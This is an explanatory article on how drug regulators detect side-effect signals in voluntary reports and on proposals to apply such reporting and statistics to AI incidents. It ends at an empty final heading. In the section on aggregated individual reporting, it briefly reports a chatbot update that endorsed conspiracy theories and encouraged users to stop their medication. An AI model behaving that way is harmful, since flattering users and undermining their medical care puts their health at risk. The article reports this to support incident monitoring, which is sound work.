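# Using drug-safety signal detection to find emerging harms in AI incident reports

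## How do drug regulators search voluntary reports for unknown side effects?

Drug-safety signal detection is the routine search of side-effect reports for previously unknown harms from medicines. Drug regulators collect these reports from patients, health professionals and manufacturers. They then calculate which drugs and reactions appear together more often than expected from the rest of the collection, and pass the most striking combinations to experts. This comparison is called disproportionality analysis, and regulators have relied on it for more than two decades. More recently, some researchers have suggested applying the method, or the reporting systems behind it, to artificial intelligence, although using the statistics this way is still mostly a proposal. The data would come from AI incident databases, which are public collections, mainly of news reports, about events in which an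 AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

### What trials miss

Regulators approve medicines largely on evidence from clinical trials, and trials are small. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 new medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. Excluding medicines for rare diseases, a median of 1,708 people per medicine had taken at least one dose before approval.

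A group of that size can easily contain no case of a rare reaction. If a drug harms one user in 10,000, the chance of at least one case among 1,708 people is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,708, or about 16%. A reaction that affects one user in 1,000 would still be absent about 18% of the time. A single case would rarely show that the drug was the cause, because people taking a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial needs about 23,500 people in each arm to show that a drug doubles the risk of an illness that affects one person in 1,000, and nearly 118,000 in each arm if the illness affects one in 5,000.

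A real example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that was already on sale in 2007 when a pooled analysis of trials linked it to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. With a background rate of about 36 heart attacks per 10,000 patients, a single trial would have needed some 60,000 people to detect an increase of that size. The US regulator later restricted the drug's prescription, and the EU regulator suspended it.

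Trials miss slow reactions too, because few people stay in a trial for long. The international guideline for long-term medicines asks companies to follow only 300 people for six months and 100 for a year. Of the 84 medicines for chronic use in the same analysis, 49 reached the market after fewer than 1,000 people had taken them for a year or more. Trials also often leave out children, older people, pregnant women and anyone taking several medicines at once, as *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* points out, so they may miss reactions that occur only in those groups.

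Regulators mostly keep watching for side effects after approval rather than demand bigger trials, which would cost more and delay access to new treatments. Exposure (how many people use a product, or how much they use it) rises steeply after approval. Alison Cave, chief safety officer of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said in 2025 that patterns nobody could see among the thousands of people in trials can emerge once millions take the product.

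### The Yellow Card scheme and FAERS

This kind of watching became an organised activity because of thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy around 1960. In 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* suggesting that the drug caused malformations in babies. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that McBride had seen malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%. The letter was in effect a spontaneous report, meaning one that a patient, professional or company sends in about a suspected harm outside any planned study.

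The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to gather such reports routinely. Any health professional, patient or patient's representative may send one, and companies must by law pass on the reports they receive. The MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a set of slides from 2022, gives the usual volume before the pandemic as around 40,000 reports a year. In 2021, there were about 425,000 reports for COVID-19 vaccines alone. Numbers have since fallen, but the MHRA still assessed over 101,000 side-effect reports in 2024–25. The public now submits more reports than any other group.

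The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept its drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and most research on the American data uses that name. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the FAERS data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The FDA designed AEMS to replace seven separate databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food, tobacco and veterinary products.

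### What a report contains and what it cannot show

The MHRA's *Freedom of Information request (FOI 21/1292)* (2022) lists four elements that a valid Yellow Card needs: an identifiable reporter, some detail that identifies a patient (an age group or initials are enough), a reaction, and a suspect medicine or vaccine. Reporters need only a suspicion. This requirement is deliberately low because if reporters needed proof, regulators would learn of new dangers late or not at all.

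No single report can establish that a drug caused a reaction. The patient's underlying illness or another drug may have produced the symptom, and the FDA warns that nobody has verified the contents of the reports it holds. The UK regulator, the MHRA, weighs reports cumulatively, together with other evidence, and records no verdict on whether the drug caused the reaction in an individual case (*FOI 24/278*, 2024).

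The reports also do not show how many people took the drug. Fifty reports of liver injury would be alarming if 10,000 people took it, but perhaps unremarkable if 10 million did. For this reason, users of AEMS must first acknowledge a notice that the data alone cannot establish how often an event happens or support a comparison of event rates between products. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes this notice.

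Many side effects are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions among patients and could therefore count how many never reached a reporting scheme. The median share unreported was 94%, which *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites from the review. Serious reactions also went mostly unreported. The median was 95% for more serious or severe reactions in hospital studies, and 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

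Reporting rates vary with the condition, the product, public interest and media attention, according to *Heart Diseases*, a written answer to Parliament by a health minister, Zubir Ahmed (2026). Regulators therefore cannot correct for under-reporting by multiplying every count by the same number, such as the 17 or so that a uniform under-reporting rate of 94% would imply. Asked about two kinds of heart inflammation, Ahmed replied that the MHRA had no estimate of under-reporting for either.

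Disproportionality analysis checks whether a reaction, such as liver injury, makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of the reports on other drugs. Regulators use it because they cannot tell from reports what fraction of a drug's users had the reaction. The comparison does not require the number of users, and under-reporting roughly cancels out as long as people's readiness to report does not depend on the particular combination of drug and reaction. Publicity about a suspected side effect can break that condition.

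### One report's path through the UK regulator

Suppose a patient develops jaundice three weeks after starting a long-established medicine, and their general practitioner sends in a Yellow Card report. The MHRA aims to process 90% of initial reports within 24 hours and managed 97% in September 2026. Staff check that the report contains the four required elements. If a hospital doctor has already reported the same patient, they merge the two reports, because duplicates would inflate the count.

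The reaction also needs a standard name. One reporter may write "jaundice" and another "skin went yellow", and a computer would count those as different events. Regulators solve this with a shared vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The FDA codes its reports in MedDRA, and the MHRA's criteria for serious reactions also refer to it.

The report now counts towards a drug-event pair, which is one drug and one reaction that appear in the same report. Specialised software compares the number of reports for each pair in the database with the number expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated. The MHRA turned to software because it was receiving too many reports for people to review every one, as they had under the older method. By 2022 over 1,000 were arriving each week. Statistical filtering removes about 85% of the pairs. For established medicines, the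 MHRA checks the remaining pairs for serious reactions that the product information does not yet list, and for listed reactions whose frequency seems to have changed.

Staff review some reports regardless of their statistical score. They review fatal and serious reports every week, and separate rules pick out reactions in children, harms to a child from a parent's medicine, and a list of "alert" conditions. Assessors also review new UK reports on medicines under additional monitoring, mostly new drugs, without filtering them by score. The software still calculates a score for these reports, but assessors use it only for reference. The regulator therefore relies on the statistical filter most for older drugs with many reports.

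If the jaundice pair passes screening, physicians, pharmacists and scientists review it. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*, an older public guide to the process, describes them searching the medical literature, trial data, company records and foreign databases for evidence of cause and for features, such as age or genetics, that might raise some patients' risk. They may also ask the general practitioner further questions. They do this to decide whether they have a signal, which is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve investigation, but does not prove cause.

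At a signal review meeting, the agency then either closes the issue and notes this in the minutes, or opens a case folder and assigns a priority that sets the timetable. After a full assessment, it can add a warning to the leaflet, lower the recommended dose, restrict who may take the drug or make it prescription-only. It seldom withdraws a medicine. The actions that followed Yellow Card reports in the year to November 2025 were typical in scale and included safety advice on pancreatitis with weight-loss medicines and liver-function checks for women on certain menopause treatments.

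This workflow dates from 2022, and the MHRA has since finished a multi-year restructuring of the Yellow Card system, so some details may have changed. The division of labour is the same, and the agency's current notice to reporters still describes a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists who weigh reports alongside other evidence.

People use the statistic only to choose which pairs to examine, since the software can miss real side effects and flag coincidences. The FDA posts a quarterly list of drugs with potential signals, and states that listing a drug means the agency is evaluating a possible risk, not that it has found one. Some of these evaluations lead to no action.

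Acting on early suspicions can also do harm. Sheikh's *Towards next-generation pharmacovigilance capabilities for the UK* describes the case of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Small analyses suggested that it might cause heart and psychiatric problems, and the FDA required its most prominent type of warning. A large study of UK patient records later compared varenicline with other drug treatments for smokers and did not confirm the extra risk. Smokers who avoided varenicline because of the warning may have given up an effective treatment for little gain in safety.

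### Replacing the drug with an AI system

There is no Yellow Card scheme for AI, but there are collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database gathers public accounts, mostly news stories, of harms and near-harms involving deployed AI systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find such events in news coverage from around the world.

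The idea under study is to replace the drug with an AI system and the reaction with a harm. The drug-event pair then becomes a system-harm pair, such as a named chatbot and financial fraud, or a make of self-driving car and collisions with cyclists. If fraud made up a much larger share of the incidents involving that chatbot than of the incidents involving other systems, the pair would go to an investigator. As with drugs, calculating the ratio of these shares would not require knowing how many people use the chatbot, and the ratio would not show that the chatbot was to blame.

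Drug-safety reporting already covers some AI systems. The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medical devices, and NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026) lists software, apps and artificial intelligence among them. A doctor who suspects that a diagnostic algorithm has harmed a patient can therefore report it to a regulator with the staff to investigate and the power to act. But if a general-purpose chatbot gives someone ruinous financial advice, the most likely record is a newspaper story, and nobody is obliged to follow up the case even if it is entered in an incident database.

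## How are the ratios calculated, and how often do they find real side effects?

All the common measures start from the same four counts. For each drug-event pair, the software sorts every report in the database into a two-by-two table:

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the drug | a | b |
| Reports on all other drugs | c | d |

The total, a + b + c + d, is N. The bottom row stands in for a control group, because the database has no records of people who took a drug and stayed well. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that this assumes the other reports cover a diverse mix of products, most of which do not cause the event. The share of those reports that names the event then roughly reflects how often it happens to people taking any medicine.

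### Four measures from one table

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares two shares:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares two odds:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

A high ROR may be luck if it rests on a handful of reports, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula:

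95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The smallest of the four counts has the most influence on the width of the interval, so a pair with three reports has a wide interval however large the database is.

The other two measures use an expected count, E, which is the number of reports that would name both the drug and the event if the two were unrelated:

E = (a + b)(a + c)/N

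The information component (IC) puts the comparison on a base-2 logarithmic scale:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected. Each additional point doubles the ratio.

The MHRA teaches the arithmetic with an imaginary database of 100 reports. Twenty name paracetamol, ten name rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue), and eight name both. So a = 8, b = 12, c = 2 and d = 78, and the expected count of reports naming both is 20 × 10/100 = 2.

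| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed over expected | 8/2 | 4 |
| PRR | (8/20)/(2/80) | 16 |
| ROR | (8 × 78)/(12 × 2) | 26 |
| IC | log₂(8.5/2.5) | about 1.8 |

The first two results differ because the database is tiny and paracetamol accounts for a fifth of it. Eight of the ten muscle-breakdown reports are on paracetamol, and those same reports raise the expected count. Even if all ten named paracetamol, observed over expected could not exceed 5. The PRR has no such limit because its comparison group excludes the drug's own reports. With 1,000 times as many reports on other drugs, in the same proportions, observed over expected would rise to 15.9 and the PRR would still be 16.

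The ROR would still be 26. Odds and shares diverge when an event makes up a large part of a drug's reports. For example, 8 reports with the event and 12 without give odds of 0.67 but a share of 0.4. For an event in 1% of reports, the two are almost the same. The ROR's 95% interval in the example runs from about 5 to 137, so the data suggest an association but leave its strength very uncertain.

### Shrinkage and the EBGM

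Ratios are least reliable when the expected count is close to zero. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a pair with one report where 0.01 were expected. The raw ratio is 100. A simple Bayesian model, built on the assumption that most ratios are modest, reduces it to 2.94.

This adjustment is called shrinkage. In that model, it amounts to adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count (1.5/0.51), and the 0.5s in the IC formula do the same. The adjustment matters less as reports accumulate. With 100 reports against 1 expected, the raw ratio is again 100, but the shrunken ratio is 67.

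The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses the database itself to set the amount of shrinkage. The software uses the observed and expected counts for all pairs to estimate how the true ratios are distributed. It assumes that the pairs fall into two groups, a large one with ratios near 1 and a small one with higher ratios. It then combines this distribution with the count for one pair to get a range of plausible values for that pair's ratio, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of those values. A pair with two reports ends up close to what is typical for the database, while a pair with hundreds stays near its raw ratio. Because the calculation depends on the whole database, the four counts in the paracetamol example are not enough to work out its EBGM.

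The two-part assumption can fit the data badly because many drug-event pairs have no reports. Some of these pairs are impossible, such as an injection-site reaction to a tablet. Tan and colleagues recommend checking for an excess of zero counts before using the method.

### Where regulators draw the line

For serious reactions to established medicines, the MHRA looks for an EBGM of at least 2.5, an EB05 of at least 1.8 and at least three reports. The EB05 is the lower end of a 90% interval around the EBGM, so under the model the true ratio has a 95% probability of being above the EB05.

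Other users set different thresholds. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual ones as an EB05 of at least 2, a PRR of at least 2 with three reports and a chi-square statistic (a test of whether the excess is more than chance) of at least 4, or an IC whose lower 95% limit exceeds 0. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, calculates that limit as IC − 3.3/√(a + 0.5) − 2/(a + 0.5)^1.5. In the paracetamol example the limit is about 0.6, so the pair meets the threshold. The 2025 study of rhabdomyolysis considered only drugs with more than 100 reports of the condition, a far stricter minimum.

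A low threshold flags more pairs than staff can check, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. The EMA guideline advises limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. It cites evidence that these ratios tend to rise with a drug's true relative risk, so requiring a high ratio could miss reactions that a drug makes only somewhat more common. But according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses*, the correlation is weak, and a PRR of 16 does not mean that a drug multiplies the risk by 16.

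Testing many pairs also produces false signals. If a regulator tested 100,000 drug-reaction pairs with no real link, about 2,500 would in theory have a 95% interval entirely above 1 by chance. Tan and colleagues warn that the PRR and ROR can produce too many false discoveries because they treat each pair separately. Some researchers therefore require several measures to agree. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* accepted a reaction only if it passed the thresholds for all four measures. This is stricter, but the measures don't independently confirm one another because they are all calculated from the same reports.

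### Why nobody needs to count the users

Each cell of the table is exposure multiplied by the rate at which the harm occurs and the chance that someone reports it. Suppose this chance is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the drug and one that depends only on the event. For instance, doctors may report more readily on new drugs, and report deaths more readily than upset stomachs.

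For the drug of interest, let X be exposure, r₁ the rate of the event, r₂ the rate of all other events, and s the drug's reporting factor. The same letters with a prime mark (′) refer to all other drugs. The event factors are t₁ for the event and t₂ for all other events. Then:

- a = X × r₁ × s × t₁
- b = X × r₂ × s × t₂
- c = X′ × r₁′ × s′ × t₁
- d = X′ × r₂′ × s′ × t₂

In ad/bc, both exposures and all four reporting factors appear once above the line and once below it. They cancel, leaving:

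ROR = (r₁/r₁′) / (r₂/r₂′)

The ROR therefore measures how much more common the event is with this drug than with other drugs, relative to the same comparison for all other events. In *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) proved that under-reporting does not bias the ROR, whether it is general or specific to one drug or one reaction. For the PRR, exposure and the drug factor cancel exactly, but the event factor cancels only approximately, and only when the event makes up a small share of reports.

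Differences in reporting that are specific to one drug-reaction pair do not cancel out in the ROR. If publicity triples the reports of one reaction to one drug, a triples and so does the ROR, although nobody's risk has changed. Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as another example. Doctors and patients expect it from chemotherapy and rarely report it. They report it relatively often with terbinafine, an antifungal that people commonly take for unsightly nails, even though it is a rare reaction to that drug.

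The formula also shows that the method cannot detect a product that raises every harm equally. If a drug doubles the rate of the event and of all other events, the ROR is 2/2 = 1, the same as for a drug that does no harm. A drug whose users have unusually few other problems will also have a high ROR for an event that it does not make more common. A product's total number of reports might reveal a general rise in harm, but the EMA guideline notes that growing use and publicity also increase that total.

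### What happened when regulators tested the method

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether the PRR would have given earlier warnings. The researchers applied it to the EU's report database for September 2003 to March 2007 and flagged any pair with at least three reports and a lower 95% limit above 1. In that period, regulators added 532 reactions to the official information on 191 medicines, and 405 of these reactions were medically important.

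| When the PRR flagged the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than standard methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Later than standard methods | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not during the study period | 109 | 26.9% |

The 217 early flags came 2.45 years sooner on average, but staff would have had to assess 1,561 flagged pairs, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early. The researchers reviewed the 188 reactions that the PRR had flagged late or not at all and found no clear explanation for 77 of them. They concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside established methods.

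An earlier flag might not have led to an earlier warning to patients, because an assessor in 2004 might have looked at a flagged pair, found three reports with little detail and closed the case. The study also could not count reactions that neither method found, because it took its list from those that regulators had already accepted. Still, a gain of more than two years on half the important reactions is large, and seven assessments for each is a tolerable workload for an agency with the staff to do them.

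Choosing a different statistic would probably not have changed much. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 algorithms, built on five disproportionality methods, against known reactions to 220 products. They used seven databases (four belonging to companies, one national and two international). The choice of statistic made no appreciable difference to the performance users could achieve, but the thresholds strongly affected how many real reactions an algorithm found and what proportion of its flags were correct.

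The algorithms ranked similarly across databases, but their absolute performance differed, so Candore and colleagues advise users to test a method on their own data. They also found that the proportion of correct flags fell over a product's life. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to wider and more varied use of the drug and partly to the growing number of background reports.

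### Confounding, notoriety bias and masking

Confidence intervals and shrinkage help account for chance but not for systematic errors. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) use the IC and nearly 40 million reports in VigiBase, the WHO's global database, to show how such errors arise.

There were 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of stroke. This is confounding, in which an outside factor affects both who takes the drug and who suffers the event. Comparing similar patients helps correct for it. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 involved insulin and stroke, against 166 expected, so the excess disappeared.

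Confounding can also hide an association. Finasteride, which mostly men take, had 59 reports of breast cancer when 47 were expected, a difference that could be chance. Among men alone, there were 47 reports when 1 was expected. Studies of patient registries have reached conflicting results, so the link remains uncertain.

Notoriety bias occurs when publicity about a suspected side effect increases reports of that drug and reaction together. It does not cancel in the ROR because it is specific to the pair. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, against 0.03 expected. A fraudulent and since retracted paper then claimed a link, and in 1999 the count was 42, against 0.4 expected. The lower limit of the IC rose from about −2.3, well below the threshold, to about 5, a very strong signal, even though the vaccine does not cause autism. Fusaroli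 and colleagues suggest plotting the score over time beside the dates of publicity, lawsuits and official warnings. A sudden jump after a news story suggests notoriety bias, although a real new hazard could also produce one.

Masking has the opposite effect, with many reports about one product hiding a signal for another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. These reports raise the expected count for every other drug. In 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis against 23 expected, and the pair was flagged only from 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis, venlafaxine had 14 reports in 2003 against 6 expected, enough to flag the pair seven years earlier.

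The UK faced the same problem on a larger scale in 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines accounted for about 87% of the year's reports. Vaccines produce their own typical reactions, and their reports contain few other events because most recipients are healthy. Mixing these reports with those on medicines would raise the expected count for some reactions and lower it for others. The MHRA therefore analyses vaccines separately. It compared each COVID-19 vaccine with other vaccines only, and also with medicines and vaccines together. It assessed booster doses, mixed schedules and children's doses separately.

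Reports that are not independent of each other also distort the ratios. The cancer drug docetaxel, for example, had 886 reports of anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure) against 101 expected. Of the 886, 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, injury and pain. That combination occurred only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think these reports probably came from a single lawsuit. Without the reports that shared this combination, the count was 67 against 97 expected.

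These corrections can introduce new errors. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, had 70 reports of anaemia when 23 were expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, so one check is to look only at leukaemia patients. Among them the excess disappeared, with 33 reports when 36 were expected. But this check may have hidden a real effect, because the comparison group then consisted largely of other leukaemia drugs that also had many anaemia reports. Splitting the data also leaves fewer reports in each group. According to the EMA guideline, analysing subgroups improved detection in large international databases but may not do so in small ones.

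Some real signals never show up in the ratios. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, fewer than the 37 expected. The WHO's monitoring centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 by reading the 16 reports it then had. They came from eight countries, and 15 named montelukast as the only suspect. In four cases the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient started again.

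## Who has proposed monitoring AI this way, and what exactly do they propose?

Most proposals for bringing drug-safety methods to AI include a reporting system but not the PRR or ROR. The proposed systems would have places to send reports, common vocabularies, legal protection for people who report, and someone responsible for acting on the reports. The most fully developed statistical proposal is a method for finding the people a system harms most, whereas the PRR and ROR are used to find harms that are unusually common with one product.

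### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 P. J. Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for applying the ideas of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, to algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) sets out five practices to copy from pharmacovigilance.

| Practice | With medicines | Proposed for AI in healthcare |
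|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied groups of patients | Tests on data from other hospitals, later dates and different clinical settings |
| Case reporting | Anyone can report a suspected reaction | Anyone in contact with the system can report an error, with the software version and the events that led up to it |
| Standard data | A shared vocabulary, MedDRA | Shared terms for describing data and models |
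| Causality assessment | Doctors stop the drug and sometimes restart it | Investigators reproduce the error and test each component's part in it |
| Telling users | Leaflets list known reactions by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database |

Causality may be easier to assess for AI than for drugs, because investigators can rerun a stored version of a system many times without putting another patient at risk. Drug leaflets would be harder to copy for AI. Leaflets class a reaction as very rare if it affects fewer than one user in 10,000, and reports alone cannot supply such a rate for either an algorithm or a drug.

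Balendran and colleagues also describe how AI differs from drugs. Developers can update a system much more easily than a company can change a medicine, and the system's performance depends on the hospital's equipment, working practices and other software as well as on the patients. A report that gives only the product's name could therefore refer to any of several quite different systems.

This proposal borrows the reporting system and the investigations that follow, but not the statistics. The article never names disproportionality analysis. The closest reference is in a short summary of the article, where Balendran mentions better detection of safety signals as a benefit of standard terms.

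### A government reporting system

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose a reporting system for general-purpose AI, run by the government or in partnership with it. They drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, then compared 11 existing systems on five design features: which events to report, how to keep the rules up to date, who must report, how to protect those who report, and who sees the data.

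They would begin with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with minor reports. The agency would review the list regularly. California has similarly amended its data-breach reporting law repeatedly, for example to cover biometric identifiers.

Developers would have to report events on the list, while users and businesses that build on the models could report voluntarily. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Companies may hide problems if reporting them leads to a lawsuit or a fine, so Gailmard and colleagues suggest legal protection for those that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. One precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator. People who report to it gain protection from penalties such as having their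 flying certificate suspended.

Agencies would share reports with each other and release anonymised data to researchers. They would extend suitable existing channels, so reports about AI in medical devices would go to the FDA. Outside researchers can contribute a lot, as in one partnership with regulators where academics found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and passive surveillance had missed.

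Gailmard and colleagues, too, borrow the reporting system. They say researchers may develop new statistical techniques for the data and cite two papers on drug reports, but the word "disproportionality" appears in the main paper only in the title of one of them. Their database would cover only a short list of severe failures, so the ratios could show which kinds of severe failure are typical of a system, but not whether severe failures make up an unusually large share of its problems.

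In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including pharmaceuticals. They found that systems rarely serve both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because a company will hesitate to volunteer information to a regulator that can fine it. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two aims, whereas Gailmard and colleagues rely more on legal protection.

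Wei and Heim also stress the value of collecting reports from many kinds of people. In a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. Knowledge of AI incidents may be just as scattered among developers, businesses and users.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, made adverse event reporting one of its eight principles for the state. The endorsement was not entirely independent, because Gailmard and Spence were in the report's writing group and their co-author Daniel Ho was a senior adviser.

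### Estimating exposure instead of avoiding it

Gailmard and colleagues concede that regulators could not judge the size of a risk without also knowing how often people use a model or enter a particular type of prompt. Disproportionality analysis does not need these figures, but two teams with some members in common have tried to estimate them using methods from epidemiology and public health.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start with a precise question, such as in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate harm and use separately for two periods. They class a risk as "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and as "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is not. They give no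 estimate when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted harms into six phases, from no known cases to rare and under control. They divided self-driving car incidents by the test miles that California records. They had no such figure for deepfakes, so they used the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, at best a rough guide to how many people make deepfakes. They concluded that statistical models could not reliably determine a harm's phase and that experts should decide with the models' help.

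### Aggregated individual reporting

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that members of the public report directly on the AI systems they encounter. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, about a week later, OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

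Users spotted the problem, which OpenAI had not caught in advance, and likes and reposts on Twitter roughly indicated how many people shared the experience. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that this helped prompt OpenAI to withdraw the April update. They contrast it with Reddit posts from about the same time, which described severe mental health crises after long periods of using ChatGPT but led to no comparable action. The comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI could deal with the update by restoring the old model but had no equally quick remedy for the crises. They are more convincing when they argue more broadly that social media will miss faults that affect few people or do not make an entertaining post.

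In their alternative, people affected by a particular system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines these reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to action, such as reverting to an earlier version.

The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or charity. A developer can fix a fault but may prefer to ignore or conceal it. An outsider has to rely on publicity or the courts, and may run out of money. One hospital system has tried collecting doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments. Researchers grouped similar comments and found types of error that might endanger patients.

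Some evidence suggests that developers need human reports as well as automatic monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But these were operational incidents, and the figure may not hold for harm to the public. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that organised groups could flood a public reporting system with complaints, and that many people who suffer harm may never learn that they can report it.

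This proposal borrows the reporting system and the general idea of searching reports for patterns. One of its models is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), whose staff look for reactions that turn up unusually often. The proposal does not specify which statistics to use and does not name disproportionality analysis. It also excludes collections of news events about many different systems, such as the AI Incident Database.

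### A test for over-represented groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to combine the reports. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans, and applicants can report unfair treatment. If one group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 20% of the reports, the software may be treating that group worse.

For each group, the test asks whether

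share of reports > β × share of users

The administrator chooses β. A value of 2 means that the test looks for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports.

The administrator updates the calculation each time a report arrives. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false alarms. The proposed test keeps the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below α, a level set in advance, however long it runs.

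In one version, the administrator starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. Suppose β times the group's share of users is 20%. With a moderate stake, a report from the group might multiply the money by 1.4, and any other report would multiply it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the group sends more than that, the average multiplier is above 1.

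With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the test flags a group once its dollar grows to 29/0.1 = 290 dollars. The chance of ever reaching that sum in a fair game is at most 1 in 290, so the chance of any false flag across all 29 groups is at most 10%.

Two other versions count the group's reports and flag the group when the count exceeds the limit by a safety margin. The "finite-sample" version uses a margin wide enough for the guarantee to hold however few reports there are. The "asymptotic" version uses a narrower margin and usually flags the group sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports.

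### What a flag says about harm

A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. The two effects multiply:

share of reports/share of users = relative risk × over-reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Over-reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the same figure for all users. If the left-hand side is at least β, and the group over-reports by at most a factor b, then

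relative risk ≥ β/b

In the example that Dai, Gradu and colleagues give, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. But b cannot be determined from the reports. If the group might over-report by a factor of 2, the same flag guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.875, so its members may suffer harm less often than average.

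### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

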